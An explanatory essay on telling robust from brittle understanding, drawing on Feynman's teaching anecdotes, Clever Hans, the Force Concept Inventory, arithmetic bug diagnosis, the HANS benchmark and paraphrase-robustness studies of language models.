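# How to tell robust from brittle understanding with paraphrases, explanations and concrete examples

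## What robust understanding is, and why a right answer does not prove it

Teachers, examiners, psychologists and AI developers ask questions to find out whether a learner understands something, but a right answer is weak evidence by itself. The learner may grasp the concept, or may have picked up a pattern that happens to fit the test questions. To tell which, a tester can reword the question, change its details, or ask for an explanation or a concrete example. If the learner relied on a pattern, they should fail some of these follow-ups.

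In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman*, the physicist Richard Feynman (1997) recalls teaching future teachers in Brazil, in a building that overlooked a bay. He gave them strips of polaroid, a material that passes only light vibrating in a certain direction, and asked how they could find that direction with a single strip. Nobody knew, even after he told them to think of the light coming off the bay. Then he asked about Brewster's angle, the angle at which light reflecting off a material such as water is fully polarised, meaning that it vibrates in one direction only. The students immediately recited the law, with the direction of polarisation and the formula for the angle. They did not connect it with the water outside until Feynman had them look at the bay through the polaroid and turn the strip. They had memorised a law about "a medium with an index" without knowing that water was such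 a medium.

A candidate Feynman heard at an oral entrance examination is a harder case, because this student could calculate. He told the examiners that light passing through a sheet of material at an angle comes out parallel to its original path but shifted to one side, and he calculated the size of the shift. Afterwards Feynman asked him what would happen to the image of something on the table if he looked at it through a glass book and tilted the book. The student said the image would turn by twice the angle of the tilt, which is the rule for a mirror. He could do the calculation correctly, but only when the problem was described the way the textbook described it.

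These are one man's recollections and cannot show how common the condition was. But Feynman (1963), in *The Problem of Teaching Physics in Latin America*, told the bay story in much the same way at a conference in Rio de Janeiro, when the events were more recent. *Feynman and his lectures on physics teaching in Brazil* dates his first lecture on the subject to 1952. In the Rio speech, he compared the students to a book whose index has an entry for "Brewster's Law" but none for "sun reflecting on bay".

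Half a century earlier, psychologists in Berlin had met the same problem in a horse. Hans, who belonged to a Mr von Osten, tapped out answers to sums with his hoof, and also appeared to read, tell the date and recognise musical notes. He answered strangers even when von Osten was away, which made fraud hard to believe, and in September 1904 a group of thirteen men reported that they had found no tricks. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) describes the experiments that settled the matter. He mainly compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. Hans correctly tapped the number on a card in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody could see the card. In another test, two people each whispered a number in his ear, so that only Hans had both, and he gave the right sum 3 times in 31, compared with 29 times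 in 31 once the questioners knew the sum.

Tests with large blinders showed that Hans needed to see the questioner. He got 2 of 35 trials right when he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could. Pfungst noticed that people leaned forward slightly after asking a question, to watch the hoof, and that Hans then began to tap. When the count reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up a tiny amount, and Hans stopped. Finally, Pfungst gave the signals on purpose. He asked for 13, stayed bent until the count reached 20, and got 20 taps. He asked for 3 plus 4 and got 14. This last test is the most convincing part of the work because the cue produced wrong answers as readily as right ones.

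The blinder trials also show how a careless test can mislead. An earlier set of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had looked round the edge. He answered correctly in 72% of those. Anyone who counted them among the trials in which he could not see, as von Osten did, would have put his score without sight at about 53% and concluded that he did not need to see the questioner.

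### The terms

A small arithmetic problem will illustrate the definitions. A car travels 60 kilometres at 30 km/h and then another 60 kilometres at 60 km/h. Average speed is total distance divided by total time. The first part takes two hours and the second takes one, so the average is 120 ÷ 3, or 40 km/h. A tempting wrong answer is 45, halfway between the two speeds. But if the car instead drives for two hours at each speed, it covers 60 + 120 = 180 kilometres in four hours, so 45 is correct.

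*Robust understanding* is a grasp of a concept that gives right answers across the wordings, cases and tasks to which the concept applies. *Brittle understanding* is success on familiar questions that does not carry over when the wording, details or task change in ways that someone who grasps the concept should be able to handle. A *shortcut* is a rule or memorised pattern, such as taking the midpoint of the two speeds, that gives right answers to some questions without the concept behind them. A *probe* is a question or task chosen because robust understanding and a shortcut would lead to different responses. The trip with equal distances is a probe for the midpoint rule, since the rule gives 45 and the correct answer is 40. The trip with equal times is a valid question about average speed, but it cannot be a probe for that rule because the midpoint is the correct answer. For Hans, the card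 that nobody could see was a probe, whereas more correct answers like the many that the thirteen men had already watched would have given them no new information.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), formal assessments of it began in psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things they could not verify directly, such as personality. Understanding cannot be verified directly either. In Feynman's account of an engineering school, a lecturer dictated the sentence "Two bodies are considered equivalent if equal torques will produce equal acceleration", and a student already knew that the examination would ask when two bodies are equivalent. Students could answer by repeating the sentence, so the question has high construct validity as a test of memory but very little as a test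 of mechanics.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have made this problem pressing. Developers train such a model on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, and usually train it further to give helpful answers. The text includes textbooks, examination papers and worked solutions, so it may contain a standard question, or thousands like it, before anyone tests the model. Training strengthens whatever patterns improve the prediction. Sometimes the pattern is the concept itself, which helps predict the next line of a worked solution, and sometimes it is a turn of phrase that tends to go with a certain answer. A test score does not show which of these the model is using. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that AI researchers nevertheless mostly report scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions,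 as if they were capabilities.

An accuracy score can hide inconsistent answers. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models on matched pairs of questions about chains of things in front of or behind one another. On chains of length 1,024, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a mean accuracy of 73.1% but got both questions in a pair right only 56.8% of the time. It answered only one question correctly in about a third of the pairs, which suggests that it did not securely grasp the relation at that length.

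### Understanding as a set of abilities

"A grasp of a concept" is a metaphor, and philosophers have tried to replace it with something a person could check. The most useful attempt for this purpose is Alison Hills's account of understanding *why* something is so, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* sets out in full. Someone can accept on another person's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. In her account, understanding why requires six abilities beyond believing the correct reason. The table applies them to the 40 km/h trip, where the fact to explain is that the average falls below the midpoint, and the reason is that the car spends longer at the lower speed.

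| Ability | With average speed | Probes that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Find the bad step when a tester explains the trip wrongly | Repairing a faulty example; follow-up questions in an interview |
| Explain the fact in one's own words | Say why the slow part counts for more, without reciting the formula | Request for an explanation |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | From two hours slow and one hour fast, conclude that the average is below 45 | Rewordings of the question; added details that make no difference |
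| Do the same in a similar case | From one hour slow and three hours fast, conclude that the average is above 45 | Changed numbers; changed facts that alter the right answer |
| Give the reason when told the fact | Told that the average was 40, say that the car spent longer at 30 | Request for an explanation |
| Do the same in a similar case | Told that another trip at these two speeds averaged 50, describe such a trip | Producing an example |

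The second row resembles a rephrasing test that Feynman recommended to science teachers in *What is Science?* (1969). The last row is harder than it may seem, because taking midpoints cannot produce 50. A learner who understands that the average is weighted by time can offer one hour at 30 and two hours at 60.

A tester can compare a learner's explanation with the same learner's answers, to see whether the stated reason would have produced them. This kind of probe fits no single row. Hills's list requires both explaining and inferring, but a learner could in principle do each separately, by reciting a rehearsed explanation and using a midpoint rule to get the answers.

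On a strict reading, a learner who lacks any one of the six abilities does not understand why the fact holds. Hills softens this by allowing that people can have the abilities to different degrees and that some cases may call for further ones. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that the list is too narrow for moral matters because it leaves out first-hand experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa accept that understanding involves abilities but deny that these abilities are special, since ordinary knowledge and scientific testing need abilities too.

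A tester can ignore most of this dispute. According to *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences*, virtually all philosophers agree that a person can know a correct explanation by rote without understanding it, and they widely agree that such a person lacks some ability to infer or reason. They disagree about which inferences matter. This disagreement does affect testers, who have to choose which inferences to test and should state their choice.

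Asking learners whether they understand is no substitute for testing them. Psychological research described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that people often think they understand how the pedals drive a bicycle when they are badly mistaken. Similarly, the engineering candidate who gave Feynman a wrong answer said "No, sir!" when asked whether he had mixed up the glass with a mirror.

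### Understanding of what, and how much

Understanding is always understanding of something, such as arithmetic, magnetism or Buddhism. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) therefore defines it relative to a scope, which is a set of questions together with the probability of drawing each one. Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1. A learner understands the scope if its average score reaches a passing grade, for example 0.7, and its probability of giving a "ridiculous" answer, one that scores 0, stays below a very small limit. A tester can set this limit by deciding how long the learner should go without a ridiculous answer. If the chance of getting through 100 random questions without one is to be at least 95%, the limit *r* has to satisfy (1 − *r*)<sup>100</sup> ≥ 0.95, so *r* can be at most about one in 2,000.

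The definition is based entirely on answers, a choice that other researchers dispute, but it is still useful here. To apply it, the tester must say what the learner is supposed to understand. That scope includes natural rephrasings of a question, so a learner who can answer only the textbook wording has not covered the subject. Leyton-Brown and Shoham also decline to set the limit on lapses at zero, partly because we credit people with understanding when they perform well and very occasionally say something absurd.

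Within a scope, understanding comes in degrees. The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives the example of a second-grader who thinks that human beings descended from apes. Strictly, that is false, since both descended from a common ancestor, but the child grasps something about evolution that a child who denies it does not. *Explicating objectual understanding* treats understanding of a subject as a matter of degree on several dimensions, including how far a person can use the theory. It also places a threshold above which we say outright that someone understands. That threshold may well depend on the purpose. A pupil who can solve every problem about a two-part trip understands average speed well enough for a school test, but may still be lost when the speed changes continuously.

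### Competence and performance

Hans shows the risk of crediting a learner with an ability it lacks. It is also common to overlook an ability that a learner has. *Competence* is what a learner can do, and *performance* is what it does on a given test. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models, whose capacities cannot be established by one success or ruled out by one failure. A pupil who knows how average speed works may still write 45 because she misread the question or ran out of time.

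Models can also fail a task despite having the capacity it is meant to test. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) lists three causes: task demands unrelated to the capacity, limits on computation, and interference between processes inside the model. The paper argues that a failure shows the capacity is missing only if no equally good explanation of the failure leaves the capacity in place. The required answer format is often the cause. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models that cannot reply in the form required by one test of reasoning about false beliefs, yet may show the relevant competence in the probabilities they assign to the possible completions. Comparisons with people can also be unfair when the human participants receive instructions and practice trials and the model gets only the question.

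This gives a tester more to check after a failure, but it does not excuse every failure. A person who perfectly understood "in front of" would probably lose track somewhere in a front-and-behind chain of 1,024, so GPT-4.1's trouble at that length is weak evidence about whether it has the concept. But for Qwen3.5-27B, one of the smaller models, *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* found that agreement between paired answers fell from 95% to 79% when the chain grew from four to eight. Overload is a much less convincing explanation at that length.

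## Writing down the concept and the shortcuts that could imitate it

A question works as a probe only if the concept and a shortcut lead to different answers, so the tester has to write both down before choosing the questions:

1. State the concept precisely enough to work out the right answer to any item, meaning any single question in the test.
2. List the shortcuts that a learner could plausibly be using instead.
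3. Work out the answer that each shortcut would give to every item.
4. Keep a set of items on which every shortcut goes wrong at least once.

For average speed, the concept is total distance divided by total time, and one shortcut is the midpoint rule. A learner who has seen more worked examples might always use the harmonic mean, which for speeds *a* and *b* is 2*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*). This formula is correct when the two parts of the trip are equally long. If each part has length *d*, the car covers 2*d* in a time of *d*/*a* + *d*/*b*, and dividing the distance by the time gives the harmonic mean. The formula fails when the car instead drives for equal times at each speed. A learner might also just remember that the answer in the textbook was 40.

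| Item | Right answer | Midpoint | Harmonic mean | Recited answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: equal distances at 30 and 60 km/h | 40 | 45 | 40 | 40 |
| B: equal distances at 40 and 60 km/h | 48 | 50 | 48 | 40 |
| C: equal times at 30 and 60 km/h | 45 | 45 | 40 | 40 |

Item A, the standard question, exposes only the midpoint rule. Item B also exposes the recited answer, but a learner who always uses the harmonic mean gets it right. That learner gets item C wrong, but one who uses the midpoint rule gets it right. No single item exposes all three shortcuts, but B and C together do. Each shortcut gives a different pair of answers to B and C, so the pair also shows which one the learner probably used. An answer of 40 on item C alone could come from the harmonic mean or from memory.

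On item B the right answer and the midpoint are only 2 km/h apart, so a reply of "about 50" doesn't show which one the learner worked out. Equal distances at 20 and 80 km/h would work better, since the right answer is 32 and the midpoint is 50. Writing the predictions down in advance is also important, because a tester can afterwards invent a rule to fit almost any wrong answer.

### Concept inventories

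Learners' mistakes are a good source of shortcuts to list. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents a multiple-choice test of Newtonian mechanics whose wrong options are based on mistaken beliefs that physics education researchers had already documented. The paper lists 28 of these misconceptions and the options each would lead a student to choose.

In one item, a truck collides with a car, and a wrong answer points to a particular belief. By Newton's third law, each vehicle pushes on the other equally hard. Students who think that a heavier object exerts a greater force can choose the option in which the truck pushes harder. Students who think that obstacles do not exert forces can choose the option in which neither vehicle exerts a force and the car gets smashed because it is in the way.

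Many physics professors at first thought the questions were too trivial to be informative, then were shocked by their students' scores. In ordinary Arizona high-school classes, the average rose from 27% before the course to 48% after it. The average after a regular introductory course at Harvard was 77%, slightly below the 80% that Hestenes and his co-authors regard as the threshold for Newtonian thinking.

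They also say that students with only moderate scores may do well on conventional tests and get good grades. They say this is because experienced teachers learn to avoid questions that students find too hard, including most of the qualitative ones, which leaves problems that students can solve by putting numbers into an equation. They give no figures comparing grades with Inventory scores, but their interviews with 16 first-year graduate students support the point. Three of the 16 had reached graduate mechanics but clearly did not understand Newton's third law. Two of those three still believed in impetus, a kind of inner push that supposedly keeps an object moving until it runs out.

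Right answers on the Inventory can also mislead. When Swackhamer interviewed 20 high-school students, he found that they fairly often chose the Newtonian option for a non-Newtonian reason. Hestenes and colleagues therefore treat a score below about 80% as an upper limit on what the student understands. Question 19, for example, was supposed to test whether students could combine several forces on one object. A high percentage got it right, but students who believed that the strongest force alone determines the motion would choose the same option. This is the same flaw that item C has for the midpoint rule, and step 3 of the procedure would have revealed it before any student took the test.

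Two other questions test the belief that heavier objects fall faster. Students did much better on the one closer to what most classes discuss, so some may have learned the answer to a familiar case without giving up the belief.

### Arithmetic bugs

When learners write their own answers, a faulty rule can predict the exact digits. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes pupils whose arithmetic looked careless but consistently followed a wrong procedure, or *bug*. One pupil added 328 and 917 and got 1,345 instead of 1,245. The pupil correctly carried a 1 from the units to the tens, but added it again in the hundreds. A child who counts carries on their fingers could do this by forgetting to bend the fingers back. The sum 41 + 9 cannot reveal this bug because it has no further column in which to add the 1 again.

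Another pupil wrote down only the carried digit whenever a column added up to ten or more. In a word problem about a family's journey, he added 2,975 and 1,828 and got 3,191. His teacher saw only the final answer and assumed he had trouble with word problems as well as arithmetic. For much of the school year, the teacher had thought his mistakes were random.

The researchers built a computer game, BUGGY, in which teachers set sums for a simulated pupil and try to identify its bug. One team saw that the pupil answered 13 to 17 + 5, and tried 18 + 6 and 43 + 79. They decided that when a column came to more than 9, the pupil added the two digits of the total. In 17 + 5, the units come to 12, and 1 + 2 is 3. Their rule fitted all three sums, but for 21 + 39 it gave 51, while the pupil answered 15. Adding every digit in the problem gives 15, and it also gives the same answers as the team's rule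 for the three earlier sums. The team went wrong by choosing sums too similar to the first one.

By 1980, researchers had used BUGGY and its successor DEBUGGY to analyse the work of thousands of students and build a catalogue of subtraction bugs. In one common bug, the student takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. This turns 15,300 − 9,522 into 14,222 instead of 5,778. The 1977 report lists more than twenty wrong answers that bugs can produce for this one problem. Some bugs produce the same wrong answer as each other, so one problem is rarely enough for a diagnosis. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, say that a student has a bug only when the bug generates all the student's answers on a test, including the exact digits of the wrong ones. Random errors would very rarely meet this standard.

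Brown and VanLehn also suggest a way to predict bugs before anyone has seen them. They delete part of the correct procedure, find the problems on which a student with the incomplete version would get stuck, and work out how the student might improvise. For example, a student who has never learned to borrow from a zero has to improvise when a problem requires it. They admit that their rules for deleting parts are inadequate, but the idea is useful to anyone listing shortcuts for a new subject.

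### HANS and word overlap

AI researchers have used the same method on language models. In a task called natural language inference, a model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were mostly checking whether the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. Their reason was that MNLI, a standard collection of training examples, contained 2,158 cases that supported this shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it.

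They described three versions of the shortcut and built a test set, HANS, to detect them. For each version, the table gives a case where it wrongly leads to "yes", along with the scores of BERT, a leading model at the time.

| Shortcut: say "yes" if the hypothesis is | Case where it fails | BERT when "yes" is right | BERT when "yes" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
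| an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, which a program generated from 30 templates. The shortcuts give the right answer on half of them and the wrong answer on the rest. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that made sense in either order, because a model could reject "The book read the student" without using the premise. They also used only verbs that appeared in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in the training examples, so that unfamiliar grammar would not explain a failure.

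BERT scored 84% on ordinary MNLI questions. If the HANS sentences had merely confused it, it should have scored around 50% on both the half where the shortcut gives the right answer and the half where it gives the wrong one. Instead, it nearly always gave the shortcut's answer. People recruited online found HANS fairly hard, averaging 76%, but they did about equally well on both halves, so word overlap probably didn't cause their mistakes.

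Ordinary test scores may not reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, and its ordinary test score was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on pairs that only swapped the subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", the scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

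Extra training on 30,000 HANS-style examples, none of them from the test itself, raised BERT's scores on HANS to 100%. To check whether the model had only memorised the templates, the researchers left some kinds of sentence out of the extra training. BERT handled some of the omitted kinds well. But when they left out passive sentences whose answer was "yes" and kept those whose answer was "no", BERT got all the "yes" ones wrong. It had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "no".

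Later models did better. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports 82% on HANS for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 52% for its own BERT models. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama and Mistral models that had not yet had the extra training that makes a chatbot. They did poorly when given only the question but much better after even one worked example, so their failures without an example did not show that they lacked the ability. Size probably matters too. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model from Google, scored only 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

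A higher total score does not always mean better understanding. When Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o each sentence with a structured outline of its meaning, its HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The outlines exaggerated small differences in wording, which made the model answer "no" more often. That helps on a test like HANS, where word overlap wrongly suggests "yes". Testers should therefore report scores for "yes" and "no" items separately, as the HANS researchers did.

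Current models can still exploit other shortcuts in this task. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from the test sentences, which made many of them difficult or impossible for people to judge. Seven large language models that answered directly kept 36–70% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI.

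The models might have memorised MNLI from their training data, so the researchers built new items that none of them could have seen. They took the premises from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026 and had two language models outside the test write the hypotheses. All eight tested models kept more of their performance on new items in MNLI's style than on new items without its usual cues, such as a "not" in hypotheses that contradict the premise. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, but it does not prove that the models depend on these cues when the nouns are present, since they may use a cue only when they have little else to go on.

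### Shortcuts that nobody listed

The method can only find shortcuts that the tester has thought of. Suppose a learner uses the harmonic mean whenever a question mentions equal distances, and the midpoint whenever it mentions equal times. She will answer all three items in the first table correctly (40, 48 and 45) without thinking about total distance or total time. A tester who has not thought of her rule has no reason to add an item that would expose it, such as a trip of 30 kilometres at 30 km/h and 120 kilometres at 60 km/h. That trip takes three hours, so the average speed is 50 km/h, which neither formula gives.

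In a simpler example from Brown and colleagues, a pupil copies out a sum, writes the 9s badly and then misreads them as 7s. A program can't diagnose this pupil if its list of possible bugs covers only the arithmetic and not the copying. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed on about half of the children they analysed. Some of those children were presumably making slips rather than following any rule, but others may have had bugs that were not on the programs' lists.

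Wrong answers that fit no listed shortcut are the best place to look for new ones. Brown and VanLehn examined such answers by hand and added the bugs they found to the catalogue. *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (Feldman, Cho and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that infers from a student's answers how the student has wrongly combined basic skills, so nobody has to list every faulty procedure first. Neither approach would catch the learner with two formulas, because all three of her answers are right, but an interviewer might if they asked her how she chose the formula.

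## Rewording questions without changing their meaning

The learner with two formulas might fail a reworded question. If she chooses a formula by looking for the words "equal distances" or "equal times", she may not know which to use for a trip of 60 kilometres at one speed and "another 60 kilometres" at a different one. Someone who understands average speed would not need those words.

A *paraphrase* is a rewording that keeps an item's meaning, and so its right answer. *Consistency* is how often a learner gives matching answers to items that should receive matching answers. To test it with paraphrases:

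1. Write several paraphrases of each item. Change only the words in some of them and only the sentence structure in others.
2. Ask someone who has not seen the learner's answers to check that each paraphrase has the same right answer and is about as hard as the original.
3. Give the learner each version separately.
4. Compare the answers item by item, as well as comparing the total scores.

Changing words and structure separately helps to explain a failure. A pupil who goes wrong only when the words change may not know one of the new words. The third step is easy with a language model, because the tester can start a new conversation for each version. But people remember the earlier versions, and may take a repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. A tester can mix the versions in with other questions over several days, or give different versions to similar groups. Comparing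 groups won't show which individuals are inconsistent, though.

The table shows some attempts to reword item A, the trip with equal distances.

| Version | Question | Usable? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A car travels 60 kilometres at 30 km/h and then another 60 kilometres at 60 km/h. What is its average speed for the whole trip? | |
| New words | A car covers 60 kilometres at 30 km/h and then a further 60 kilometres at 60 km/h. What is its average speed over the entire journey? | Yes |
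| New structure | What is the average speed for the whole trip if a car travels 60 kilometres at 60 km/h after travelling 60 kilometres at 30 km/h? | Yes |
| Ambiguous | A car travels at 30 km/h for the first half of a trip and at 60 km/h for the second half. What is its average speed for the whole trip? | No |
| Easier | A car takes two hours to travel 60 kilometres at 30 km/h and one hour to travel another 60 kilometres at 60 km/h. What is its average speed for the whole trip? | No |

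In the ambiguous version, "half of a trip" can mean half the distance or half the time, which is easy to miss. If it means half the time, the right answer is 45, so a tester who marks 45 as wrong may penalise a learner who understands the concept. The last version does have 40 as its right answer, but it tells the learner how long each part took, and working that out is the step that people who take the midpoint skip.

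### Checking that the meaning is the same

Two sentences can mean the same thing without sharing any words. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the example of "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do". A greater risk for a tester is that a synonym may fit only one sense of a word. "Financial institute" can replace "bank" in a sentence about depositing money, but not in one about tying up a boat.

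Researchers usually ask a language model to write the paraphrases, since a large benchmark needs thousands of them, and some check the results only lightly. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) had two small models, from the Mistral and Qwen families, reword school science questions for each other. A program rejected rewrites that were empty, identical to the original or much shorter, but it didn't check whether the meaning had changed. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points on the reworded questions. Navarro Carranza read some of the rewrites and found that the models had occasionally added or left out information, so some of the drop may be due to changes in the questions' meaning.

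Li, Chen and colleagues used a more careful procedure in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026). They asked models what they would deal with first in 285 situations where a person or animal was at little risk and an object was about to be damaged. In one, steady rain starts to fall on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour. To test whether the results depended on the wording, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, rewrite every question once. They told it to keep the numbers, the physical details and the order of the two options, and not to add any dangers or moral rules.

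Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then judged each rewrite without seeing each other's verdicts. Both had to accept it on four criteria:

- it meant the same as the original
- it kept the constraints of the task
- it was natural English
- it changed the wording substantially.

The last criterion matters because a rewrite that changes almost nothing is useless as a test. The judges accepted 262 of the 285 rewrites, and the researchers discarded the others without trying to repair them. The researchers also inspected 50 paraphrases and found none that changed the meaning. If they chose the 50 at random, that result is compatible with a fault rate of up to about 6%.

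The researchers gave the accepted paraphrases to four models and found no reliable shift in how often they put the person or animal first. Kimi K3, for instance, did so 16.7% of the time with the original wording and 15.7% with the new one. The result for Jev 1.13, a model that chooses between fixed options instead of writing text, is much less certain. Its share fell from 78.6% to 73.0%, and the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10. Li and colleagues say that other rewordings might have an effect. Their questions have no right answers, so the study shows how to check paraphrases better than it shows how to test understanding. One flaw in the check is that GLM 5.3 Flash was both a judge and one of the four models tested.

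A small fault rate matters more when a tester uses several paraphrases per item. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model and a separate program to check that each paraphrase asked for the same information as the original. People then judged about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed that 92–98% of them, depending on the benchmark, asked exactly the same thing. If the rest were faulty, and each item had five paraphrases with independent faults, between 10% and 34% of the items would have at least one bad paraphrase. A learner who understood everything would then look inconsistent on many of those items. Faghih and colleagues report that their conclusions did not change under stricter checks with several judges, but a tester with fewer resources would do better to write three paraphrases and read them all than to generate twenty.

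### What happens when language models get reworded questions

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the paraphrase studies, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They took almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each, and gave all the versions to 34 models. They left the answer options unchanged. The models had to reply with just the number of an option.

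Most models scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 school, university and professional subjects, 28 of the 34 models did worse, five stayed about the same and one improved. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. So the original questions were good enough for choosing between these models, but they somewhat overstated what most of them could do.

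The results look worse when compared item by item. On average, a model gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. The more accurate models were also more consistent among the larger models, but less consistent among the smaller ones. Some very consistent small models were usually wrong, so consistency is only useful alongside accuracy. Six models averaged 24% accuracy, about what guessing would produce with four options, and four of those had identical scores on all six benchmarks. Those four probably chose the same option number for every question.

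Lunardi and colleagues had not yet checked their paraphrases by hand. They argue that the paraphrases preserved the meaning because the models averaged 54% on both the first and the fifth. But the averages would also match if the first and fifth paraphrases were faulty equally often. They also point out that the number of different answers grew as they added paraphrases, which would happen with bad paraphrases too.

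#### Words and sentence structure

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) separately tested changes of wording and changes of sentence structure on 23 models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. To change the wording, a Llama model replaced words with synonyms. To change the structure, a program analysed each sentence's grammar and picked a suitable transformation, such as active to passive, which the Llama model then carried out.

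| Benchmark | Average loss with new words | Average loss with new structure | Larger models and new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points | Lost more (correlation 0.84) |
| SQuAD (finding the answer in a passage) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points | Lost less (−0.47) |
| AMEGA (medical questions, scored out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points | Lost less (−0.67) |

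Changing a question's words lowered model performance more than changing its sentence structure on all three benchmarks, and larger models were not reliably more robust. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface word patterns than on an abstract grasp of grammar.

Their own example suggests another explanation for much of the MMLU result, which is that the rewording altered specialist terms. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the right answer is "Hierarchy of needs". In the reworded version, the right answer is "Ladder of necessities", and another option has changed from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". The original terms are names of psychological theories, and the synonyms aren't, so a psychology student might well hesitate too. The researchers had told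 the Llama model to preserve specialist terms, but they don't describe having people check whether it did.

Damaged technical terms could also explain why larger models' scores fell more on MMLU, since losing a theory's name from a question can only hurt a model that knows the name. The smallest models' scores had little room to fall, because they were already near or below the level of guessing. The smaller effect of sentence structure is easier to trust, because rearranging a sentence leaves its technical terms intact.

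#### Stable totals with unstable answers

A total score can stay the same while many individual answers change. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, and graded the factual answers as right, wrong or not attempted. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the small model Qwen3 1.7B got 16.9% right with the original wording. Scoring each question by the model's most common grade across all wordings also gave 16.9%. The two grades differed on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

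Stronger models did better, but wording still affected their answers. GPT-4.1 got 94% of a set of school mathematics problems right in their original wording, but it answered 15% of the problems correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent, and so were models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. These results differ from the MMLU result of Kostić and colleagues, and are more believable because the paraphrases were better checked.

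Faghih and colleagues also recommend reporting the share of items that a model gets right in at least one wording and the share it gets right in every wording. The second is more useful for identifying robust understanding. They treat the first as a measure of knowledge that the model has but can't always retrieve, although more attempts also make it more likely to guess correctly at least once.

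#### Newer models

The newest models in that study were GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, both from 2025, and Lunardi and colleagues tested older ones. Some evidence suggests that later models are steadier, but most of it comes from slightly different tests. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with three different sets of instructions. One set was minimal, one told the model to act as an expert instructor and reason in steps, and one asked for only the letter of the answer. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% with all three, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. The instructions hardly mattered for these models, but this doesn't show how they would have handled rewordings of the questions themselves.

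*Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested five models on 200 opinion questions, each with five paraphrases that people had checked. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and the fairly large Llama 3 70B changed their answers more. Five models are too few to settle whether size or training matters more, and stable opinions don't show that a model answers correctly.

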